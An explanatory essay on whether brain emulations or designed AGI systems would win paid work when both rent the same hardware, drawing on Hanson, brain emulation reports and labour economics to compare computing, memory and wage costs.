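# Brain emulations and artificial general intelligence: which would win the work when both run on the same hardware

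## The two kinds of mind and what it means to win

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most of the mental work people do and that someone designs or trains rather than copies from a brain. Nobody has yet made an em of a human being, and whether any existing system counts as an AGI depends on the definition. If both existed and could run on the same rented chips, employers would have to choose between them for each job. Many people expect AGI to take nearly all the work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, makes the fullest case that ems could keep a good part of it. His book about a society of ems appeared in 2016.

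### Moving a mind without understanding it

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained emulation to Horgan by comparing it to moving a useful program to a new computer when it runs only on an old one. One way is to watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new program that works the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. The old program then runs unchanged, and the engineer who moved it doesn't have to learn how it works.

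In a brain, the old computer is the tissue: cells that take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. The program is whatever the person has inherited and learned, wherever in the tissue it is stored. Someone building an em reproduces the cells, and the program is copied with them. Someone building an AGI is more like the engineer who rewrites the program, but the rewrite is loose because the builder wants the abilities, not a copy of a particular person.

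According to Hanson, emulating a brain requires three technologies. The first is a scan of one brain, detailed enough in space and chemistry to show each cell's type and connections. The second is a set of models of how each type of cell processes signals, and the third is computers that are fast, parallel and cheap. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, Hanson said the resulting emulation could be attached to hands, eyes, ears and a mouth and put to work. It would remember being human a moment before the scan, so someone would have to convince it that it was the copy. He thought none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all might be within roughly a century. When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate what scientists cannot explain, Hanson replied that they need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement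 produces thought.

That reply looks a little optimistic given the state of the field. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found good progress on scanning and computing. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, down to individual synapses, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified cells. Cell models are the weakest part. Most wiring diagrams lack the molecular detail needed to determine how strongly each connection acts, and nobody can yet infer function from structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want recordings of living brains to fit and test the models, which Hanson's list leaves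 out. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. For now, any claim about how an em would perform in a job is an inference from what people do and what computers cost.

An em must also be an emulation rather than a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, whereas an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from a 2008 work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, because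 a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. A faithful em would recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary model therefore counts as a designed mind.

### What counts as an AGI

Definitions of AGI are less settled. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57 percent overall and zero on storing long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced it, but the unevenness still matters because a designed mind can be far ahead of people on one ability and very poor at another.

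A perfect score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues would show that a designed mind can compete for the work, but not that it would win. The test is meant to measure human-level AI, not what they call "economy-level" AI, so it leaves out the specialized know-how that employers pay for. It also doesn't measure price, and a faithful em of a well-educated adult would pass it on its first day, more or less by definition.

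Other researchers reject the definition altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes a table of rival definitions with an objection to each. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it does not make a system general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a looser definition, under which an AGI can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. The paper objects that this leaves out physical skills such as walking. It prefers to judge systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. For a contest over jobs, something close to Hassabis's definition is enough, since employers pay for finished work and have little reason to care whether a system counts as AGI.

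Some writers, including Eth (2017) in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, count ems as a kind of AGI. Eth divides AGI into minds built from the ground up, minds that borrow some features of the brain's architecture, and emulations of particular people. A system that borrows a few features from the brain is still a designed system, but a model of a generic human brain, one that matches no individual, falls somewhere between the second and third groups, as Eth notes. Such cases matter little to who holds a given job today, but they matter more to whose descendants hold it later.

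### Shared hardware

Hanson calls the software in human brains "brain code", along with its later descendants, whatever hardware they run on. Artificial code is software that people or machines write or train. A large language model is artificial code because nobody copied it from a brain, even though its training data is mostly human writing.

Brain code currently runs on neurons, which hardly change from one century to the next, while artificial code runs on chips, which engineers have been improving rapidly for decades. Hanson pointed out in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017) that machines have gained on people partly because of this difference in hardware. To that extent, their gains don't show which software is better.

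Copying a brain into a computer removes its hardware handicap. An em can run faster on faster chips, and its owner can duplicate it or send it across the world as a file. Eth reports Hanson's estimate that ems might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans. The estimate is a guess about a technology nobody has, but it gives an idea of how much of the present gap between people and machines Hanson attributes to hardware. He argues that once both kinds of software run on the same machines, the comparison depends on which kind does better on which tasks.

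Shared hardware means that both kinds of mind can rent the same chips, energy and environments at the same price. An environment is the surroundings a mind needs for its work, either physical, such as a robot body with cameras and hands, or virtual, such as an office that exists only as data. The ems in Hanson's talk run on racks in a vast city of hardware, but they experience themselves as sitting at desks in pleasant surroundings that cost almost nothing to provide. An AGI could rent the same robot or log in to the same office. Without this condition, an AGI might beat an em at plumbing only because its owner had a better robot.

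Even at the same price per chip, one mind may cost more to run because it needs many times more computing than the other to write the same memo. The two also differ in design. Hanson, in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, describes brain code as a big tangled package that nobody can easily break into smaller useful parts, whereas programmers can write a small piece of artificial code for a small job. Programmers have also spent decades fitting familiar software to familiar chips, while Hanson expects brain code to gain from its long fit with language, firms, law and government. He writes of "near equal" access to hardware. This caution seems right, since chips designed for artificial code may suit brain code badly even at the same rent.

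The question also assumes that buyers are free to choose by cost. Hanson applies supply and demand to a market with many competing buyers and sellers and little regulation. If a government banned ems, or gave one company the sole right to run AGI, policy would decide the outcome instead of cost. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* concedes that non-competitive futures are possible, though harder to arrange than many people think.

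### Two other questions

Whether ems or AGIs would win the work is a separate question from whether machines will outdo biological humans, though people often confuse the two. Machines may well outdo biological humans, and ems would be among those machines. In Hanson's scenario, all human workers have to retire at about the same time because ems do their jobs for less money. So a forecast that people will lose their jobs to computers is compatible with a world of ems, a world of AGIs, or any mixture. Today's evidence of software taking over office work doesn't settle the question either, because it compares software with biological humans rather than with ems.

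Winning the work can also be confused with arriving first. Hanson (1994) already treated that order as a supposition in the title *If Uploads Come First* ("upload" is an older word for em), and Eth observes that Hanson's later scenario assumes, without saying so, that ems arrive long before a designed AGI otherwise would. Coming first might help a technology keep its place, but it does not make that technology the better choice once the rival arrives. Eth would like ems to come first but expects designed minds to overtake them anyway, because the architecture of the human brain limits what an em can become and designers face no such limit. He offers this as a presumption, without figures. His claim is also about the most powerful mind each approach could eventually produce, and plenty of work does not need the most powerful mind available.

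### Three ways to win

Winning could mean taking the largest share of the work. Counting tasks is a poor way to measure that share, because a spreadsheet recalculating a thousand cells can be counted as doing one task or a thousand. Pay is a better measure because it weights each task by what someone will give to have it done. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* uses this measure to argue that brain code was still far more useful than artificial code at the time of writing, because human brains earned the vast majority of wages. By the same measure, one kind of mind wins outright if it does nearly all mental work, weighted by pay.

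A second measure is the share of the world's computing hardware that runs each kind of mind. A third is ancestry, meaning how much of future software descends from brain code and how much from artificial code, even if none of it closely resembles its ancestors.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. An insurance company spends $100 an hour on mental work. It pays $70 to a supplier of claims software, which spends $10 on chips and keeps the rest as its fee. The other $30 rents chips for an em that settles disputed claims. Artificial code accounts for 70 percent of the pay, but the em uses 75 percent of the hardware. If rival suppliers copy the claims software and compete the fee away, the company pays $10 for the software and $30 for the em. The em then accounts for 75 percent of the pay as well, although neither mind nor its work has changed. Some years later, an engineer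 takes a useful piece out of the em, builds a new system around it, and replaces both the em and the claims software. The company then uses no ems, but all of its software is partly descended from a human brain.

Hanson uses all three measures. In one essay he cites wages and also asks what fraction of resources will go to running human-like minds. In the 2017 post he argues that human-like software is at least as likely as its known competitors to have "winning descendants". This last claim is the easiest to defend but the least reassuring for ems. A commenter on Hanson's post imagined help-line ems with no concern for status, whom callers could swear at all day, and programmer ems with no sexual drives or desire for glory. The commenter doubted that most people would still see such creatures as human. If they took over the economy, brain code would have won by ancestry, but whether ems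 had won would depend on a subjective judgment about what still counts as an em.

### The 2017 polls

Hanson wrote that post because many people, perhaps most, think it obvious that computer-like systems will eventually be more productive in almost all jobs. The reasons he had heard were that such systems could lack human biases, scale better, remember more reliably, communicate over wider scopes, and be easier to understand and modify. He wanted to know whether people still expected human-like software to lose once it had the same hardware. In August 2017 he ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers, a day apart. In the first, he asked them to assume a distant future full of software and say which current kind most of it would resemble. In the second, he allowed only two kinds, software like that in human brains and software like what people write now, and asked which would win where.

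Hanson reported that only a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the familiar kind. Most of those who expected it to lose thought whole new categories of software would beat both. Hanson found this odd, because the usual reasons for betting against brain code should favour familiar software just as much as imaginary software. He concluded that most people were not relying on those reasons and simply expected the future to bring a lot of change. That conclusion is hasty, because a respondent could think that the software of 2017 had reliable memory but lacked general ability, and expect some later kind to have both.

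The polls are weak evidence. The voters were followers of Hanson who chose to answer, a year after he had published a book about ems. A quarter expected a bad loss, but the rest could include people who expected a narrow defeat or an even split as well as those who expected a win. Neither question specified whether winning meant pay, hardware or ancestry. In August 2017, the software that people "write now" was mostly code that programmers had typed. Anyone answering today would have large language models in mind, which a voter in 2017 might easily have counted among the new categories.

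## How a task is assigned when both minds rent the same hardware

How much of the work ems would hold depends on many small decisions, in each of which an employer gives one task to whichever mind does it more cheaply. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* treats the contest this way, but gives no formula. A simple one, made up for this comparison and not taken from Hanson or anyone else, is:

cost of doing a task once = p·h + D/n + s

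Here p is the price of renting one unit of hardware for an hour, and h is the number of hardware-hours the mind needs. D is the cost of developing the skill, and n is the number of times anyone uses it before it goes out of date. s is the cost of coordinating the task with neighbouring tasks, such as the time someone spends explaining an odd request or converting a file. The mind with the lower total gets the task. Because both minds rent the same hardware, p is the same for both, but the other terms can differ.

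The rule assumes that both minds finish the task to the same standard, so if one needs three attempts, all three count toward h. Rest also counts, because an em who works for 8 hours and rests for 16 occupies its hardware all day, as Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. A copy that works for 8 hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work, and he expected most em workers to be short-lived copies like this. Speed matters less, because he thought running an em twice as fast would cost about twice as much, so h would stay roughly the same.

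Because of the D/n term, the mind that is cheaper for a common task may not be cheaper for a rare one. Suppose it costs $1 million to train an em for some job and $10 million to train an AGI, but the AGI saves $1 of hardware each time the skill is used. The AGI is cheaper only if employers use the skill more than 9 million times. It could easily be cheaper for preparing tax returns but more expensive for handling disputes over medieval fishing rights.

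### Two tasks

Suppose there are only two tasks, A and B, and skill costs are the same for both minds. The AGI is better at both tasks, but by a different factor for each.

| | Hardware-hours for A | Hardware-hours for B | As given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| AGI | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, twelve hardware units can run only ems, twelve can run only AGIs, and neither kind can be converted into the other. If the AGIs do task A and the ems do task B, together they produce 12 As and 3 Bs an hour. If the AGIs do the 3 Bs instead, they have time for only 3 As. The ems then add 6 As, so the total falls to 9 As and 3 Bs. Employers therefore do better by leaving B to the ems.

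Economists call this comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at every task still gets the tasks where the gap is smallest, because the better worker's time is worth more on the others.

If any unit can run either mind, the twelve units that produced 3 Bs an hour with ems can produce 4 with AGIs. At $1 per unit-hour, a B costs $4 from an em and $3 from an AGI, so the AGIs take both tasks. The ems still have the same comparative advantage in B, but it no longer gets them any work, because AGIs can do B on the ems' hardware without giving up any As.

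David Ricardo, who made the principle famous, saw this limit. In his example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England. In a passage reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Ricardo's Words*, he says that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would gain if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and both goods were made there. He thought most capital stayed at home because owners feared for its safety outside their control and people disliked leaving their country. Neither obstacle applies to a rented chip, and its owner can replace an em with an AGI by loading a different file.

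In the same debate about human jobs, Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* claims only that comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human work. This requires a limit on AI that doesn't constrain people equally. Scarce computing is plausibly such a limit, because human brains don't run on computers. Ems lack this protection because they run on the same scarce hardware as AI. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages or the number of jobs, even for workers who keep it.

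Coordination costs can still keep a task with the em. Suppose B has to fit closely with other tasks that ems already do, so giving it to an AGI adds $1.50. The AGI's cost for B rises to $4.50 while the em's stays at $4, so the em keeps the task even when the hardware is fully rentable.

This result depends on the price of hardware. At $2 per unit-hour, the AGI would do B for $7.50 and the em for $8, so the task would go to the AGI instead. At 50 cents, B would cost $3 from the AGI and $2 from the em. Cheaper hardware therefore helps the mind that needs more of it, as long as coordination costs don't fall too. Those costs would fall if coordination were mostly communication between minds on the same chips.

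The assignment also depends on who does the neighbouring tasks. If AGIs already do them, the extra $1.50 is added to the emulation's cost, bringing it to $5.50 against the AGI's $3.

### Em pay when copying is free

In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson worked out how copying affects wages by imagining an upload who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would inherit none of her possessions and would have to look for work. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to make its life worth living. If pay is high enough, she may agree even if the copy starts out owing the price of its hardware.

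If even a few lawyers reason like this and can't collude to limit copying, copying continues until pay falls close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one person.

Hanson told io9 that the wage for a job must fall to the cost of renting and running an em's hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The first two parts correspond to p·h and D/n. He included no term for coordination, but it would be much the same for the competing ems he was describing.

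Hanson made the argument formally before he wrote the em book. Hanson (1998) announced a first draft in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and a fuller paper followed. In its simplest model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines smart enough to replace them. Investors can buy ordinary computers or machine workers at the same price. If machine workers earned more, investors would build more of them until the returns were equal. So as computers get cheaper, the wages of machine workers fall, and so do the wages of humans who do the same work.

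In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried parameter values he considered conservative, with computer prices halving every two years. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, while pay per worker halves every two years. These figures imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. If people insist on having humans do some jobs, and those jobs keep 5 percent of total output, human wages rise with the economy again and the doubling time lengthens to 27 months.

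The growth rates are less reliable than the mechanism, because in the model builders can make computers instantly and the computers never wear out. But other economists have accepted the mechanism. In a 2011 post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan wrote that he agreed almost completely with Hanson that machines would earn only their subsistence, because they would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for one another and for people.

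Hanson's model counts uploads and designed minds as one kind of labour, though, so it can't be used to predict which of them gets the job. An em can stay employed on a wage that just covers its hardware, but it can lose the work to a rival that needs less hardware. In the two-task example, competition among AGIs brings the price of B down to $3, while an em doing B must pay $4 for its chips. A human in that position could move somewhere cheaper, but the em has already cut every expense except the hardware it runs on. Hanson wrote of copies that run out of money and have to be "evicted" from brain and body.

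### What could keep pay above hardware cost

Reluctance to be copied probably couldn't keep emulations' wages up. Hanson conceded that few people now would work at subsistence level, but copying selects very quickly for the few who would, and lenders would look for them because they are the most likely to repay. A comment in *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong forum thread, makes a similar point. It is enough to find people who would agree to new copies that earn low wages, even if they wouldn't give everything to an employer.

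A family of copies could instead have one office decide how many copies to make and set prices well above running cost to recover the cost of training, much as software companies do. This works while no outsider has the skill, but once an AGI can do B for $3, the family can't charge $6.

A legal cap on copying that covers ems but not AGIs would raise em wages, giving employers a reason to hire AGIs instead. Hanson doubts that even broad limits would work. He told io9 that places with high minimum wages would lose business to places without them, and that employers would evade the law with hidden copies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that modest enforcement could maintain only modest restrictions, given how much wealth cheap machine workers would offer. He may underrate governments, since large data centres are hard to hide and a state that controlled the supply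 of advanced chips could enforce substantial limits.

Supply and demand set the price of an em's labour whether the em is free, in debt or a slave, and Hanson notes that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. But some rights would change h. If the law forbade owners to end a copy after its shift, an em with 16 hours of rest would need three times as much hardware per hour of work as the short-lived copies it replaced. Hanson suggests retiring the copy to a very slow life instead, which would cost less.

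Owning chips is a better defence, but it protects the em more than its job. In Hanson's growth model, people who hold a steady share of all capital get richer while wages collapse. An em with savings could likewise live on rent. If it instead used four of its own units to do B, it would earn $3 from hardware it could have rented out for $4. It could afford to keep working this way, but it would give up $1 each time.

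### Models of pay when computing can replicate work

Recent economics research has mostly been about what happens to human pay, and its results apply only partly to ems. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) measures each kind of work by the amount of computing needed to replicate what one person does, which is h with a human as the unit. He assumes that this amount eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, that total computing grows without bound, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

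The model distinguishes work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy, from work that could stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, such as (perhaps) hospitality. Computers end up doing every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo argues that if people and computers each specialized according to comparative advantage, the computers' output would keep growing while the people's output stayed fixed, and an economy that needs both would stop growing. Ems with separate hardware would face the same limit in the two-task example. If buyers wanted 100 Bs an hour, the twelve em units would still make only 3, and AGIs would make the rest.

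In Restrepo's model, a person earns at most the value of the computing it would take to replace them. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes 50 units of computing and each unit yields $1 of output, the accountant earns $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Wages as a whole end up higher than before AGI, but their share of income goes to zero because computing keeps growing faster than the population. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that civilization might someday reach 10^54. Eight billion brains together would perform fewer than 10^28.

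An em uses computing to do its job, so it doesn't belong among Restrepo's workers, even though it is psychologically human. It is one way of turning computing into work, and in a competitive market the cheapest way determines how much computing a human saves by doing a task. The human accountant is worth $50 because she saves 50 units. An em accountant that needs 50 units saves nothing, and all of its pay goes to the owner of the chips.

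The more comforting results apply only to biological people. Restrepo shows that total wages can't fall, because a small group of workers could leave and produce what they did before AGI, so the market has to pay them at least what they would make that way. He grants that the argument fails if the group needs other scarce inputs that the AGI economy also wants. Ems always need such an input, because they have to rent chips to run. Restrepo also expects that people may keep some non-essential work because computing has more valuable uses. An em waiter would take computing away from those uses, just as an AGI waiter would.

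In the model, an AGI's h for a task is infinite until somebody works out how to make it do that task. Until then, the em keeps the work whatever its own hardware costs. Restrepo finds that people with skills that machines can't yet replace can earn a large premium, which disappears when machines can do the last of their tasks. An em would probably lose the premium much sooner, once its owner or its family had made enough copies.

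Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh make a related assumption in *AGI Scenarios*. They break human work into small, unchanging tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do any task below a threshold, which rises over time in line with regularities such as Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do. In their model, if there is no limit to how complex valuable work can be, some tasks always lie above the threshold and people can go on earning from them. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and people have to compete with them on every task. A faithful em could do whatever its original could, so people would no longer be the only ones able to do the hard tasks. Ems might keep doing those tasks in competition with AGIs for a long time, at wages close to hardware cost.

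Other results depend on how closely machines replace people and on what else is scarce. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which the economy could run without any workers but wages are still high, because human labour adds something that machines don't quite duplicate. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* assumes that the supply of AGI workers grows much faster than factories, roads and other physical capital, so each extra worker adds less and wages crash. Imperfect substitution would help ems in a different way. If some buyers wanted work with a human character, ems could keep that work even at a higher cost, but copying would still stop their pay from rising much above the price of chips.

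Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat wages and labour's share of output as separate outcomes. Likewise, an em's wage could be tiny even if ems as a group received most of the money spent on mental work.

### Chips that suit one mind better

This assumes that a chip is equally useful for running emulations and AGI, which may not be true. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* describes brain code as built for many slow units working in parallel, and artificial code as mostly built for fewer, faster units working in sequence. If engineers made different chips for each, that would restore some of the protection that separate hardware provides.

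In the two-task example, suppose an AGI needs three times as long on a chip designed for ems, so 3 hours for A and 9 for B, while the em still needs 2 and 4. AGIs on their own chips, at $1 an hour, do A for $1 and B for $3. An em can therefore charge no more than $3 for B, which lets it pay up to 75 cents an hour for its chips. An AGI could afford only about 33 cents an hour for those same chips, so their owner keeps renting them to the em for less than $1 an hour, and ems go on doing B.

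Ems keep B only as long as their existing chips last. A factory that can make either type at the same cost will make the one that rents for $1. For ems to keep B permanently, their chips would have to be at least a quarter cheaper to produce and run. Electricity weakens the protection further, because a data centre can send power to either type of chip. If power is scarcer than chips, specialized chips protect ems only if they reduce the energy ems use per task.

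The premise of equal usefulness looks fairly good at present. Large language models run on highly parallel graphics chips, and so do the large brain simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed. But chip makers already have customers who want hardware for AI and none who want it for ems, so specialization would most likely begin with chips for AGI. The first ems would have to rent chips on which their h was higher than it needed to be, because no chips designed for ems would be available.

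## How much computing each mind needs for the same work

In the cost formula, h is the number of hardware-hours a mind needs for a task. For an em, h depends mostly on how much of the brain's biology the model has to copy. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when incoming signals push its voltage past a threshold. The spike travels to other cells through contacts called synapses. A programmer can model this in more or less detail, and nobody knows how much detail the em needs to behave like the person.

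Zanichelli and colleagues compare ways to simulate a single cell. The simplest common model tracks only the cell's voltage, which builds up with input and leaks away without it. This takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations for the same millisecond. Modellers can also divide a cell into compartments so that one branch can react separately from another, but each compartment adds more operations. They can even follow individual atoms, though Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to run a brain this way, because even special hardware gets through only a few microseconds of simulated time.

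### The 2008 estimates

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible, and the years in which the two projected that supercomputers would be fast enough for each.

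| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire and how strongly they connect | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and channels within each cell | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 |

The third level needs ten million times as much computing as the first, so if an em at the first level cost $1 an hour to run, one at the third would cost $10 million an hour. The roadmap's full range was from 10^15 operations per second for the crudest model to 10^30 for the finest.

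The first date was only a few years too early. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, passed 1.5×10^18 operations per second in 2024. But machines of that class typically cost about $600 million, so reaching the speed doesn't make an em affordable.

### What a human-scale em would need now

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain", because nobody has settled which biological details matter. They work through two simplified scenarios. One uses the simplest neurons, and the other uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each and synapses whose effect changes for a short time after use. They conclude that a human brain in the second scenario would need a cluster close in capability to the largest built for AI, such as xAI's Colossus.

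Max Schons, who helped lead that work, gives rounder figures in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. He writes that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need about 10^19 operations per second, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and some 20,000 graphics chips.

These estimates could easily be too low. Both scenarios leave out the chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain at once and the non-neuronal cells called glia, and a very detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. They also leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so the resulting em couldn't form new memories. It might discuss a contract sensibly in the morning and not remember the discussion that afternoon. To make an em that can learn a job, builders would have to store more information about each synapse and keep updating it.

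Most of the arithmetic in a brain emulation goes into updating synapses. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses, the computer updates each one every 0.1 milliseconds, as such simulations typically do, and each update takes ten operations. The emulation then needs roughly 10^19 operations per second. Nearly all of them are wasted, because in most of those intervals no spike reaches the synapse.

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each synapse receives one spike a second on average and each update takes 100 operations, 10^14 synapses need 10^16 operations per second, a thousand times fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect this method to reduce computation by several orders of magnitude. They warn that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages change continuously, and that keeping track of the events can cancel out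 the reduction when many cells fire at once. Most software for graphics chips doesn't yet support the method well. Some experimental chips are built for it, but the largest system they mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses, so a brain with 10^14 would need nearly 800 of these systems.

### Why memory is the harder limit

An event-driven em must still store every synapse, including those that do nothing for minutes at a time. This is one reason Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main hardware limits for mammalian brains. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one to five of the human-scale models Schons describes.

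Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions an earlier brain simulation that was limited by memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the simulated synapses. He didn't have that much storage, so his program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, the speed of reading memory 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to roughly 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links. If prices follow the same pattern, a mind that needs a lot of memory for each operation benefits less from better chips than one that needs little.

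The largest attempt so far shows the effect of slow links between chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of biological speed, so an eight-hour working day would take 40 days. Schons blames communication for most of the slowdown, since chips sat idle waiting for messages. Nothing suggests that the model could have done any work. The team had cut the number of synapses per neuron to about 600, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, and had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

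### Matching the brain without copying it

Carlsmith instead asked how much computing is enough to do tasks as well as the brain does them, given the right software. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith put most weight on estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. A simple estimate of this kind assumes that 10^14 synapses each pass on one spike a second and that each spike takes ten operations to process, which gives 10^15 operations per second. He found a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible.

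His second method takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do, such as part of the visual system, and scales the artificial system's computing up to the whole brain. He trusted this method less, partly because researchers aren't sure what else those regions do. A third method sets an upper limit, using the brain's energy use and a physical limit on how much computing that energy could support. He mentioned a fourth, based on how much information moves around the brain, but hadn't checked its estimates.

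Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. AI Impacts reports that K. Eric Drexler arrived at a figure below 10^15 by comparing AI systems with brain regions that do similar jobs. Carlsmith warned that his numbers were rough and that he wasn't a neuroscientist. His estimates also assume, as he acknowledged, enough memory and communication to keep the processors busy, which is a big assumption for ems.

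His central figure is 10,000 times lower than the one Schons gives for a human-scale simulation. Both can be right, because reproducing a system's physical activity can take far more computing than doing its job. A commenter on the AI Impacts page gives the example of the Z80, a 1970s processor that a cheap modern chip can emulate perfectly by following its instructions. Simulating a few large molecules in water takes an extremely fast computer, even though the molecules do less useful computing than the Z80. A brain also uses much of its machinery to stay alive and work with unreliable parts. A designer who knew what a circuit was for could leave that machinery out.

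However, Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. Someone who builds an em doesn't have to find that software, but pays for extra hardware every hour the em runs.

### One memo, two minds

Suppose an employer wants a 1,000-word memo, which an em running at human speed can write in two hours. Suppose also that the em has 10^14 synapses, stores each in one byte, and needs 10^15 operations per second. These assumptions favor the em, because Schons's figures would multiply the memory by 10 to 30 and the operations per second by 10,000.

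For the designed mind, imagine a language model with 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Schons gives that as the rough size of the leading AI models in late 2025. The imagined model uses only 50 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Each parameter used requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 10^11 operations. Suppose the model processes 20,000 tokens across what it reads, its rough work and the memo. The calculation ignores the extra work of relating each token to earlier ones.

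| | Em | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one byte per stored value | 100 terabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Operations | 10^15 per second | 10^11 per token |
| Length of the job | 7,200 seconds | 20,000 tokens |
| Operations for the memo | 7.2×10^18 | 2×10^15 |

The em uses 3,600 times as many operations as the model. In one second it uses as many as the model needs for 10,000 tokens, several times the length of the memo.

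The ratio is only suggestive, because the two memos may not be equally good. The model might invent a figure that someone has to find and correct, while the em might remember that the client prefers a phone call. The model might also write the better memo. The formula includes retries and corrections, but nobody can measure these for an em, because ems don't exist. The comparison is meaningless for tasks the model can't do at all.

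Counting operations also understates how much hardware the em needs. Suppose each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly what Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for Colossus imply. One chip at peak speed could do all the em's arithmetic, but the em needs 1,250 chips to hold its synapses. A brain's irregular wiring would keep chips below peak speed, so the arithmetic might take 10 or 20 chips, still far fewer than 1,250. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the memo costs $5,000.

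Hanson expected an em running twice as fast to cost about twice as much, which fits an em whose main cost is arithmetic. But an em whose main cost is memory occupies the same chips at any speed, so its owner should run it as fast as they allow. At ten times human speed, the memo takes 12 minutes and costs $500.

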